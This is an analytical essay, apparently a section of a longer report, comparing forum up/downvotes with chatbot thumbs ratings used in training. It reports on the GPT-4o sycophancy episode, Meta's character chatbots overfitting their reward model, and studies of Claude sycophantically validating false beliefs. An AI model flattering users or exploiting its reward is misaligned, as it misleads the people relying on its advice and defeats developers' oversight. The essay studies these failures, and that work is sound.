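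In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the episode on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer explanation of 2 May lists several changes made at once, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

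The two explanations differ on whether the use of ratings was new. The first describes ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the longer one says that the update introduced the additional reward. The company may have previously used ratings in another way, such as to select training examples.

The invented votes from earlier show how an extra reward can reverse the main reward's preference. Suppose the main reward favors the measured reply about route 9 over the flattering one by 0.006, and a developer adds the score from clicks, multiplied by a weight c. The flattering reply leads on clicks by 0.020 if only upvotes count and by 0.015 if downvotes count too, so the total favors it when c exceeds 0.3 with upvotes only, or 0.4 with both. Counting thumbs-down ratings lets the developer give clicks a third more weight before the total favors the flattering reply, but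 it doesn't remove the threshold. A threshold would also explain how several changes could each look harmless in separate tests and still produce a sycophantic model together.

OpenAI writes that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This can be true even if most flattery never gets a thumbs-down. In the invented example, only 1% of readers give the flattering reply a thumbs-down.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between replies and their patterns of use. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users who had tried it liked it.

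*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail, based on their newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Test users were more likely to return daily to this version than to the other candidates. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. After OpenAI withdrew the version, its staff concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This diagnosis is more specific than OpenAI's public one, although "exchanges that users liked" could include more than thumbs-up ratings.

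OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the version the company restored was also sycophantic. If the reward from ratings really was new in April, some of the flattery must have come from something else, and the ratings amplified a tendency the model already had. That fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues.

The episode shows that a thumbs-down button doesn't by itself prevent flattery. The button may still have reduced it, but OpenAI has not described a version of the model trained on thumbs-up alone for comparison.

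### Clicks that Meta demoted

Users design Meta's character chatbots and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mostly for entertainment and company. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions from 2024 and 2025, all of which the team tried to make more engaging. The main reward came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies.

The team also trained models to predict five user reactions: sending another message within ten minutes, giving a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and leaving a written comment. It used only the predictors of another message and of a thumbs-up, which had performed most consistently. The paper gives no results for the thumbs-down predictor, so thumbs-down ratings may have been too rare, too noisy or unhelpful.

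Even the thumbs-up predictor had faults. As described earlier, it undervalued clarifying questions and detected the kind of request. It also favored long answers and the pleasantries people use to end a chat, much as the heart predictor had favored "bye", and it gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages. If someone has enjoyed a conversation for ten turns, a thumbs-up on the eleventh reply may have little to do with that reply.

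The team therefore kept the click predictors out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate replies. The best reply to each prompt becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The chatbot is still trained on clicks, but it has fewer chances to exploit the predictors' mistakes because the team builds the set of winning replies only once per version. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot would keep writing new replies and moving toward higher scores.

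#### What went wrong in version 12

Version 12, from November 2024, was the team's clearest failure. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on traffic from real users, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a week-long test, engagement depth, the amount of use per active user, fell by 2.9% (interval −5.6% to −0.2%). Engagement breadth, roughly how often people used the chatbots, did not change.

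The high score on user traffic came from a reward model trained on annotators' choices between replies, not on clicks. "User traffic" describes where the conversations came from. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes version 12's failure to overfitting, meaning that the chatbot had learned to exploit this reward model's errors. A later passage gives version 12 as one reason for keeping click predictors out of reinforcement learning, but doesn't state that version 12 was trained on them. The failure is therefore better evidence about optimizing too strongly for any learned reward than about thumbs-up ratings.

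In response, the team set a rule that the reward model should not prefer a new version more than 65% of the time. Version 14 exceeded that limit, at 68.1% on user traffic, but still raised engagement depth by 11.2%. The gap in this rate between the two kinds of traffic looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 percentage points for version 12 and 11 for version 14.

The evidence on emojis is also unclear. The main text describes a spike in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, but in the appendix, 15.9% and 16.7% of their replies contain an emoji, compared with 20.2% for version 10 and 27.8% for version 1. The spike may have been in the number of emojis per reply, or measured on different prompts.

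In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before scoring it, so the reward model couldn't detect them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of training. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes this to the chatbot's tendency to copy the style of earlier turns in a conversation. People on forums also adapt to the style around them, so this copying may be the closest thing a model has to following local norms. A change of style during training on clicks may therefore have a cause other than the clicks.

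A chatbot's tone can also become warmer without training on user clicks. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 56% in version 7, before Meta had launched the chatbots to the public. Annotators, who chose the more engaging replies, may have caused much of this rise. The effect of clicks is also uncertain for GPT-4o, because many things changed at once. It is clearer in Meta's experiment with hearts, because the three copies differed only in the weight given to hearts.

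### How companies use ratings now

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let concerns about personality block a release even when user tests look good. It did not promise to stop training on ratings. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback," without explaining what had changed, and that it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

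OpenAI's documents from 2026 are no more specific. Its data policy, updated in March, still says that ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, states that the company may train on interactions from ChatGPT and from Codex, its programming tool, but doesn't mention ratings. A thumbs-up could therefore serve as a reward, a way to choose training examples, or only a measure of how well a model is doing, and these uses carry very different risks.

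Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* allows the company to train on rated conversations from the consumer versions of its chatbot, Claude. The company may also train on rated conversations from the commercial versions. It lists research and the study of user behavior as other possible uses of feedback. Neither page describes a rating as a reward.

Anthropic has also measured sycophancy directly, in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Its classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. According to results quoted by Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

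People outside the company don't know what part ratings played in training Claude, so they can't attribute these figures to clicks. But relationship support was also among the uses in which hearts rose most at Meta. If this pattern holds for other chatbots, clicks may reward a model most in the conversations where flattery is already most common.

### What the cases show about adding a thumbs-down

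The three deployments differ in much more than their buttons.

| Feature | Meta's hearts | GPT-4o update | Meta's characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks used | Approval only | Approval and disapproval | Thumbs-up and further messages, for ranking only |
| Comparison | Same model without hearts | Earlier version, several changes at once | Previous version each time |
| Reported change in style | More cheerful, more farewells, fewer questions | Flattery, validation of doubts and anger | None clearly due to clicks |
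| Sycophancy test | None reported | None before release | None reported |

The companies used different models, users and weights, so we can't conclude from the first two columns that approval alone makes a chatbot cheerful and that adding disapproval makes it flattering. Meta's cheerful chatbot may also have been flattering. OpenAI recognized the flattery in its chatbot after people complained about it, while Han and colleagues don't report looking for any in Meta's.

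Meta's experiment with hearts is the best controlled of the three, and it supports the sixth prediction, that the effect on a model grows with the weight on clicks. Hearts, farewells and the loss of helpfulness were all greater at the higher weight than at the lower one. But the experiment compares training on hearts with training on no clicks, which is like adding an upvote button to a forum that had no buttons. OpenAI's update, if the reward was new, resembles adding both buttons. Seven subreddits in the study by Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues went from both buttons to upvotes only, and none of the three deployments tested that change.

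The experiment with hearts allows a rough comparison with another Reddit result. Political subreddits scored lower on a measure of demagogic language with upvotes only than with no votes. That score depends mainly on emotional language, including warm adjectives, and Meta's chatbot used more emotional language when it trained on approval. Someone who relied on the Reddit result would probably have predicted a fall in the score and been wrong. Part of the mismatch arises because the measure was built for political arguments and makes little sense for friendly chat, where a cheerful goodbye can raise the score without being demagogic.

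GPT-4o modestly supports the third prediction, that downvotes do little against flattery. If users often gave flattery a thumbs-down, those ratings should have held it back, so the outcome is some evidence that they didn't. But a weaker main reward or the new memory feature could have produced the same outcome even if thumbs-down ratings reduced flattery a little.

A smaller experiment by Han and colleagues gives some reason to collect disapproval. They took pairs of replies that annotators had compared, randomly discarded one reply from each pair, and labelled the other 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on complete pairs. This result supports training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more than training on clicks such as hearts, although Han and colleagues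 present it as support for the latter. A 0 in the experiment always meant that the annotator had preferred the other reply, whereas a 0 in the heart data usually means that the user did nothing.

Meta was already collecting thumbs-down ratings, so it could have tested their effect. It could have trained a fourth copy of the model on hearts and thumbs-down ratings, with the same total weight as hearts alone, to see what disapproval adds. The team would have needed to count flattery and useful questions as well as hearts. A fifth copy, trained on an irrelevant reward with that same weight, would have shown how much of the damage comes from the clicks themselves and how much from the other rewards having less influence. OpenAI gives this reduced influence as part of the explanation for its results, as do Han and colleagues for theirs.

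## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The comparison matches the voter with the user, the author with the model, the score with the reward, and the site's ranking with the training objective. Researchers can check each pair using surveys, interviews and usage logs. None of the pairs matches closely. A mismatch may change only the size of an effect, or it may reverse the effect, so that what improves a forum makes a model worse.

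### What a downvote means

Reddit's official etiquette is to upvote comments that add to a discussion and not to downvote a comment merely because you dislike it, but nobody has to follow this. In *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, Lu (2026) showed 180 people a request for advice about a family conflict and a reply, and let them vote on the reply. Voters could then explain that they agreed with the advice, liked it, found it valuable, wanted to see more like it, or wanted more people to see it. Lu concludes that the same button has many meanings, to different degrees, which can't be seen in the score.

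Some subreddits add their own rules. On r/AmItheAsshole, people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) reports that members should upvote the judgements they agree with but downvote only spam, harassment and off-topic comments. On r/unpopularopinion, members are supposed to upvote opinions that really are unpopular. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) reports that many vote out of habit instead, partly because Reddit's phone app and newer design don't show the reminder of this rule. The 2023 finding that forums with no buttons do worse than forums with both is based on only two subreddits, including r/unpopularopinion, so a downvote didn't always mean the same thing even within that small comparison.

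A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply is ambiguous in other ways. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) watched 13 eBay users try a feedback tool. The users disagreed about whether the thumbs applied to the text they had just received or to the whole feature. They readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant replies, but some looked for a "report" option or customer support for harmful ones. Some of the worst replies may therefore not get a thumbs-down.

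ChatGPT users who give feedback seem to report failures more than disagreement. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Among those who had written comments to OpenAI, technical problems and performance were the most prominent themes, and social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives.

This difference could reverse the prediction. Suppose 70 of 100 downvotes in a thread about the bus cuts express disagreement and 30 mark spam or false claims, while 30 of 100 thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot express disagreement and 70 report errors. Hiding the downvote button would mostly remove a penalty on dissent, which could improve the forum, but removing the thumbs-down button would mostly remove error reports, which could make the chatbot worse. Even on forums, some members opposed hiding the downvote because they used it to mark spam and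 false posts.

These shares are invented, and ChatGPT's early users are not representative of people who ask a chatbot to settle a quarrel. Someone who wants to hear that they were right may press thumbs-down because they disagree with the answer, as a Reddit voter might. The forum findings should therefore apply better to conversations about opinions than to questions about tax or code.

### How often people vote

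Negative scores are rare on Reddit. Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* covered three months of comments before the 2016 US presidential election and found that 91% had a positive score, 5% a negative score and 5% a score of zero.

The 91% figure overstates readers' approval because a Reddit comment starts at 1 point, so a comment that nobody votes on counts as positive. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* reports that most comments in its sample never received a vote. Receiving no feedback is therefore normal on forums too, so this part of the comparison holds.

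Moderation also affects how often comments get negative scores. Readers downvoted 11% of the comments that named a candidate in general political subreddits, but only 3% of those in subreddits devoted to one candidate. Pew Research Center notes that moderators of single-candidate subreddits may delete critical comments before anyone can downvote them.

Ratings of chatbots are rarer still. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analyzed how 372 Google programmers used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The programmers left around 200 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in about 36,000 turns of conversation, a rate of 0.6%. The researchers think ratings were rare because people don't want to interrupt their work.

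In the ChatGPT survey, by contrast, 53% of the people who had used the thumbs said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. That figure may be high because the survey targeted people who gave feedback, or because people overestimate how often they click. Both results could also be right if a small group leaves most of the ratings. Daily users were more likely to use the thumbs, and 21% of all respondents worked or had worked in AI or a related field, so a model trained on clicks may learn the preferences of enthusiasts.

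Users who give no feedback include both very satisfied and very dissatisfied ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages, because satisfied people often leave without commenting. Dissatisfied people may leave too. Several people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) said that when a conversation goes badly, they start a new one instead of explaining the problem.

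Chatbot feedback seems to lean towards complaints, whereas most forum votes are upvotes. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the mood of each message that followed a reply. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise found frequent negative feedback and little praise in the later turns of two public collections of chats. Clicks are probably less skewed towards complaints than written messages are, because users can get a better answer by writing a complaint but not by writing thanks.

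Companies also ask for negative feedback more often than positive feedback. Frik and colleagues examined 40 products with generative AI, 32 of which collected feedback. Nearly all of the 32 asked for negative feedback, and far fewer asked for positive feedback or for details about it. Some phone versions accepted only negative feedback. None of the forum studies covers a site with only a downvote button, so they offer no precedent for these versions.

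Removing the downvote from a forum therefore removes a small share of its votes, but removing the thumbs-down from a chatbot could remove most of its ratings. The change could affect a model much more than a forum, in either direction.

### Uneven ratings and noisy ones

If dissatisfied users rate more often, the share of positive ratings will be too low. Let q be the share of users whom a reply satisfies, and suppose dissatisfied users are k times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. Then

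positive share of ratings = q / (q + k(1 − q)).

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a chatbot with 34% positive ratings whose true quality was 83%. By this formula, dissatisfied users would have been about nine and a half times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. The only source for both percentages is Morandi and Viswanathan's own earlier filing, so the example deserves caution. In their simulations with a public dataset, the plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points.

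For training, the ranking of replies matters more than their average rating. If dissatisfied users are nine times as likely to rate as satisfied ones (k = 9), a reply that satisfies 80% of users gets 31% positive ratings, and one that satisfies 70% gets 21%. Both figures greatly understate satisfaction, but the better reply still ranks higher. Uneven rating therefore doesn't undermine the prediction as long as k is the same for every style.

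Flattery could break this condition, because people may not notice a problem with bad advice that is pleasantly worded. If k is only 3 for the second reply, that reply gets 44% positive ratings and beats the better one.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides evidence that this happens. It examined over 500,000 rated interactions with the chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the chatbot would distort what users believe, value or do. In one common form, the chatbot sycophantically validated a user's false beliefs. Interactions with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

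The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice, for example by sending a message it had written. These users often said they regretted it. Users evidently rate bad advice lower once they notice the harm. But the letter-writer would learn that the letter was weak only when the council ignored it, long after rating the reply. According to the ChatGPT survey, users could not change a rating after submitting it.

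The study can't show that the risky replies caused the approval, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, if thumbs-down ratings strongly discouraged flattery, risky conversations should have received lower ratings than average.

Random disagreement between raters is less of a problem. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* team had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies. When the team tested reward models against one randomly chosen opinion per pair, training raised accuracy only from 59% to 61.5% at best. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to between 71% and 73%, depending on the type of reward model. Accuracy on those pairs rose about as much when the training data included only one opinion per pair. A model can learn raters' shared preferences from noisy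 ratings, but more data of the same kind will not correct a bias toward one style.

### Bystanders and the person addressed

Most forum voters are bystanders, whereas the person who rates a chatbot's reply is usually the one who asked for it. Suppose the letter-writer posts the letter to the city's subreddit and gets two comments, one calling it perfect and the other suggesting two corrections. The writer has a 50% chance of upvoting the praise and a 10% chance of upvoting the corrections. For each of 1,000 bystanders, the chances are 2% and 4%.

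| Expected upvotes | Praise | Corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the letter-writer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| From 1,000 bystanders | 20 | 40 |
| Forum total | 20.5 | 40.1 |

The corrections win on the forum, but in a private chat only the first row applies, and praise wins by five to one. The same people could therefore reward frank advice on a forum and teach a chatbot to flatter when they rate replies to their own questions.

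Bystanders may also reward warmth, though. In an earlier study of 6,621 Reddit comments giving advice, Lu found that higher scores were most strongly linked to advisers sharing something about themselves and to their encouraging the person asking, as in "I think you're a great parent for caring so much". If bystanders like to see others praised, forum votes and chatbot ratings both favor warmth, differing only in how strongly. Because encouragement can be deserved, this result is weaker evidence about flattery than about a warm tone.

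Other things that please a crowd may have less appeal in a private chat. A joke that amuses many forum readers may irritate someone who asks a chatbot when the bus leaves. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) looked for qualities that highly upvoted comments share across 80 subreddits. Humor and being relatable were common in at least three quarters of the subreddits in both 2016 and 2022. Brevity was also that widespread in 2016, but not in 2022. This finding makes it less safe to predict from forum votes that chatbots will write longer replies.

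#### Pressure from the group

Bystanders also belong to a community. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed Reddit users and found they were likely to upvote 83% of viewpoints that fit the subreddit's prevailing opinion, but only 65% of those that went against it. Although votes are anonymous, users were less willing to upvote unpopular views even when they agreed with them.

Commenters feel this pressure more strongly. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* reports interviews with 20 people who discuss gun policy on Reddit. Ten of them brought up downvotes as an obstacle to talking with the other side. Reddit collapses comments that fall to a score of about −5. Some participants also complained of brigading, in which many outsiders downvote a community's posts. One participant wanted separate buttons for disagreement and for comments that break the rules.

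Thumbs-down ratings for dissent would discourage it in a model too, even though a model doesn't fear losing karma, so that part of the prediction holds. But unlike a commenter, who learns to agree with the community, a chatbot learns to agree with whoever is asking.

Brigading is also harder in a private chat. As the ChatGPT survey notes, people have to talk to the chatbot before they can rate it, so they can't vote down a reply that someone else received.

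### When votes follow votes

Forum voters can usually see how others have voted, and they may vote the same way. In the random-vote experiment in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, one upvote raised the average final score of posts by 11%, and one downvote lowered it by 5%. For comments, a downvote lowered the average final score by 37%, and later votes tended to have weaker effects.

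Votes also affect who sees a comment, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. By default, Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread, so one early downvote could push a new comment out of sight. Muchnik and colleagues found that comments recovered from an artificial downvote on a site that sorted comments only by time. This suggests that ranking causes much of the harm from early downvotes on Reddit, though the two sites also differ in other ways.

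Chatbot users judge replies separately, without seeing other people's ratings, whereas some people may upvote a comment because it is already popular. In this respect, chatbot ratings are the better measure of what people like.

Herding, in which early votes influence later ones, weakens the case for applying the forum findings to models. Suppose someone in a like-minded subreddit writes a careful comment supporting the bus cuts, and the first reader downvotes it. The comment sinks, so fewer people see it or upvote it. Hiding the downvote button protects such comments and might encourage their authors to write more. Removing the thumbs-down from a chatbot can't provide the same benefit, because the chatbot's reply reaches its reader whatever anyone else thinks of it.

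Repeated training can also amplify a small advantage, but differently from comment voting. If users like one style slightly better, the model writes more of it, and each further round of training adds to the advantage only if users keep preferring that style. A single stray click has almost no influence among a million training examples, whereas on Reddit it can push a comment far down the page.

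### Many authors and one model

A forum can change because its members write differently or because its mix of members changes. Suppose measured writers produce 60% of the comments, with a civility of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and hostile writers produce the other 40%, with a civility of 0.3. The average is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

Suppose 40% of writers are hostile and score 0.3, while the rest score 0.8, so the average is 0.6. If some hostile writers leave and their share falls to 30%, the average rises to 0.65 although nobody writes differently. The average would also be 0.65 if everyone stayed and the hostile writers improved to 0.425.

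To separate the two effects, let s be the share of comments by measured writers, m their civility and h that of hostile writers. Then

change in average = (change in s) × (old m − old h) + new s × (change in m) + (1 − new s) × (change in h).

The first term is the composition effect, and the other two make up the author effect. To calculate them, researchers need to follow individual writers, which the 2023 Reddit study did not do.

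Downvotes can change who comments, but not always by driving people out. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) examined 10.1 million comments from 2018 by 76,800 people who had commented on r/changemyview, where members invite others to argue against their opinions. It concluded that disagreement and downvotes were not enough to make people leave a conversation, though people who join such a forum are probably unusually tolerant of disagreement. In the study that Dolan reported, people even posted more after a noticeable loss of karma, apparently to repair their reputation. The gun-policy interviews suggest the opposite, but they also included people who avoid hostile communities altogether, whom a study of existing commenters would miss.

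#### Can one model have a composition effect?

A single model has no members to lose, but training can change its mix of replies. If 60% of its replies are measured and 40% are hostile, training can raise the measured share to 70% without changing how either kind reads. The average again rises from 0.60 to 0.65.

For this to happen, the ratio of measured to hostile replies has to rise from 1.5 to 2.33. Under the earlier formula for the drift penalty, with b = 0.02, measured replies would need a reward about 0.009 higher than hostile ones, or nine more net upvotes per 1,000 readers.

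Something like this happens in practice. Over the 15 versions of Meta's character chatbots, the share of preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't show how much of the drop came from choosing different kinds of reply and how much from rewording the same kinds. Clicks were also only a small part of the training.

This possibility doesn't make the prediction reliable, because hostile comments can become rarer on a forum for reasons unrelated to votes, such as moderators banning people or new members outnumbering old ones. In a model, hostile replies become rarer only if the reward for them falls relative to the reward for other replies.

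Hiding the downvote can even have opposite effects on a forum and a model. If hostile people post less when they are ignored instead of downvoted, as commenters on the news sites did, hiding the downvote makes hostile comments rarer on a forum. In a model, it removes a penalty for hostile replies and makes them more common. A composition effect therefore carries over to models only when the votes favored the writers who became more prominent.

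Chatbots also have less hostility to remove. If 1% of a model's replies are hostile, its average civility in this example is 0.795, and removing every hostile reply would raise it to 0.80. The share of flattering replies is likely to matter more for a chatbot.

Composition effects can also come from the raters. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations with disempowerment potential became more common among rated interactions between late 2024 and late 2025. Different people may have been leaving ratings. Or better models may have made fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer people left ratings about mistakes and the remaining ratings were more often about personal conversations. A developer could therefore train each version on the tastes of a different group, even with the same buttons.

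### What sites and developers do with the numbers

A forum vote has several effects at once. *Good Question!* (2026) describes an experiment that gave random upvotes to questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help. Each upvote shows the author that someone valued the question, makes the question more visible, and adds 10 points to the author's reputation. The median author in the experiment had a reputation of 15, so one upvote raised it by 67%. Reputation unlocks privileges such as commenting and voting.

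It is hard to tell, even from a randomized experiment of this kind, which of these consequences makes people write more or better. Only the signal of approval has a close counterpart in training, because a model doesn't gain privileges or a larger audience from a thumbs-up. Studies that isolate the signal, such as the experiment with green and red points, are therefore a better basis for predictions than forums where rank and reputation matter a great deal.

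Commenters can also ignore a low score, but training changes the model directly. The same pattern of votes should therefore affect a model's style more than a commenter's, unless the developer limits the effect.

Developers limit how much thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback changes a model. A penalty for drifting from the original model makes the change smaller but doesn't alter its direction. Other rewards can alter the direction, because a strong enough penalty for flattery outweighs the thumbs-up that flattery earns. The opposite may have happened with GPT-4o, when several changes together weakened the main reward.

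*Who's in Charge?* compares thumbs ratings with a developer's reward more directly. It tested a preference model, a reward model trained on choices between replies, that was meant to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and the preference model chose among them. As it chose from more replies, the share of disempowering ones among its choices neither clearly rose nor clearly fell. Raw thumbs-up ratings would have suggested a rise. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts were artificial and the ratings came from ordinary use. Still, they suggest that a developer's other preference data can cancel out a preference that appears in thumbs ratings.

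Companies may also never train on the ratings. Frik and colleagues describe ratings as a way to monitor a product and find problems, and some of their participants expected the company to pass each complaint to the right team. If a thumbs-down leads an engineer to fix a broken search tool, the chatbot improves, but through a process that the forum studies don't describe.

#### Engagement and release

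Forum operators and chatbot companies can both aim for engagement. A forum that depends on visits benefits from comments that keep people reading. Meta's character team had a similar goal, and engagement rose with seven of the eight versions it tested after the public launch. Forum findings about what keeps people involved should apply better to a companion chatbot like Meta's than to a coding assistant, whose users mainly want working code.

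But the Meta team also corrected problems of style that its rewards had not prevented. Phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" had become too common, so the team filtered repeated phrases out of the training data, which cut their use in conversations with users by 60%. Forum moderators can delete comments and ban their authors, but they can't change how everyone on a forum writes.

A company can also refuse to release a model whose style it dislikes. If it trains five versions and releases the least flattering one, the public will see less flattery than the clicks alone would predict, but the public may see more if the company releases the version that people use most. Predicting a released chatbot's style would require knowing how much weight training gave to clicks, what other rewards it used and how the company chose which version to release. Companies rarely publish all of this.
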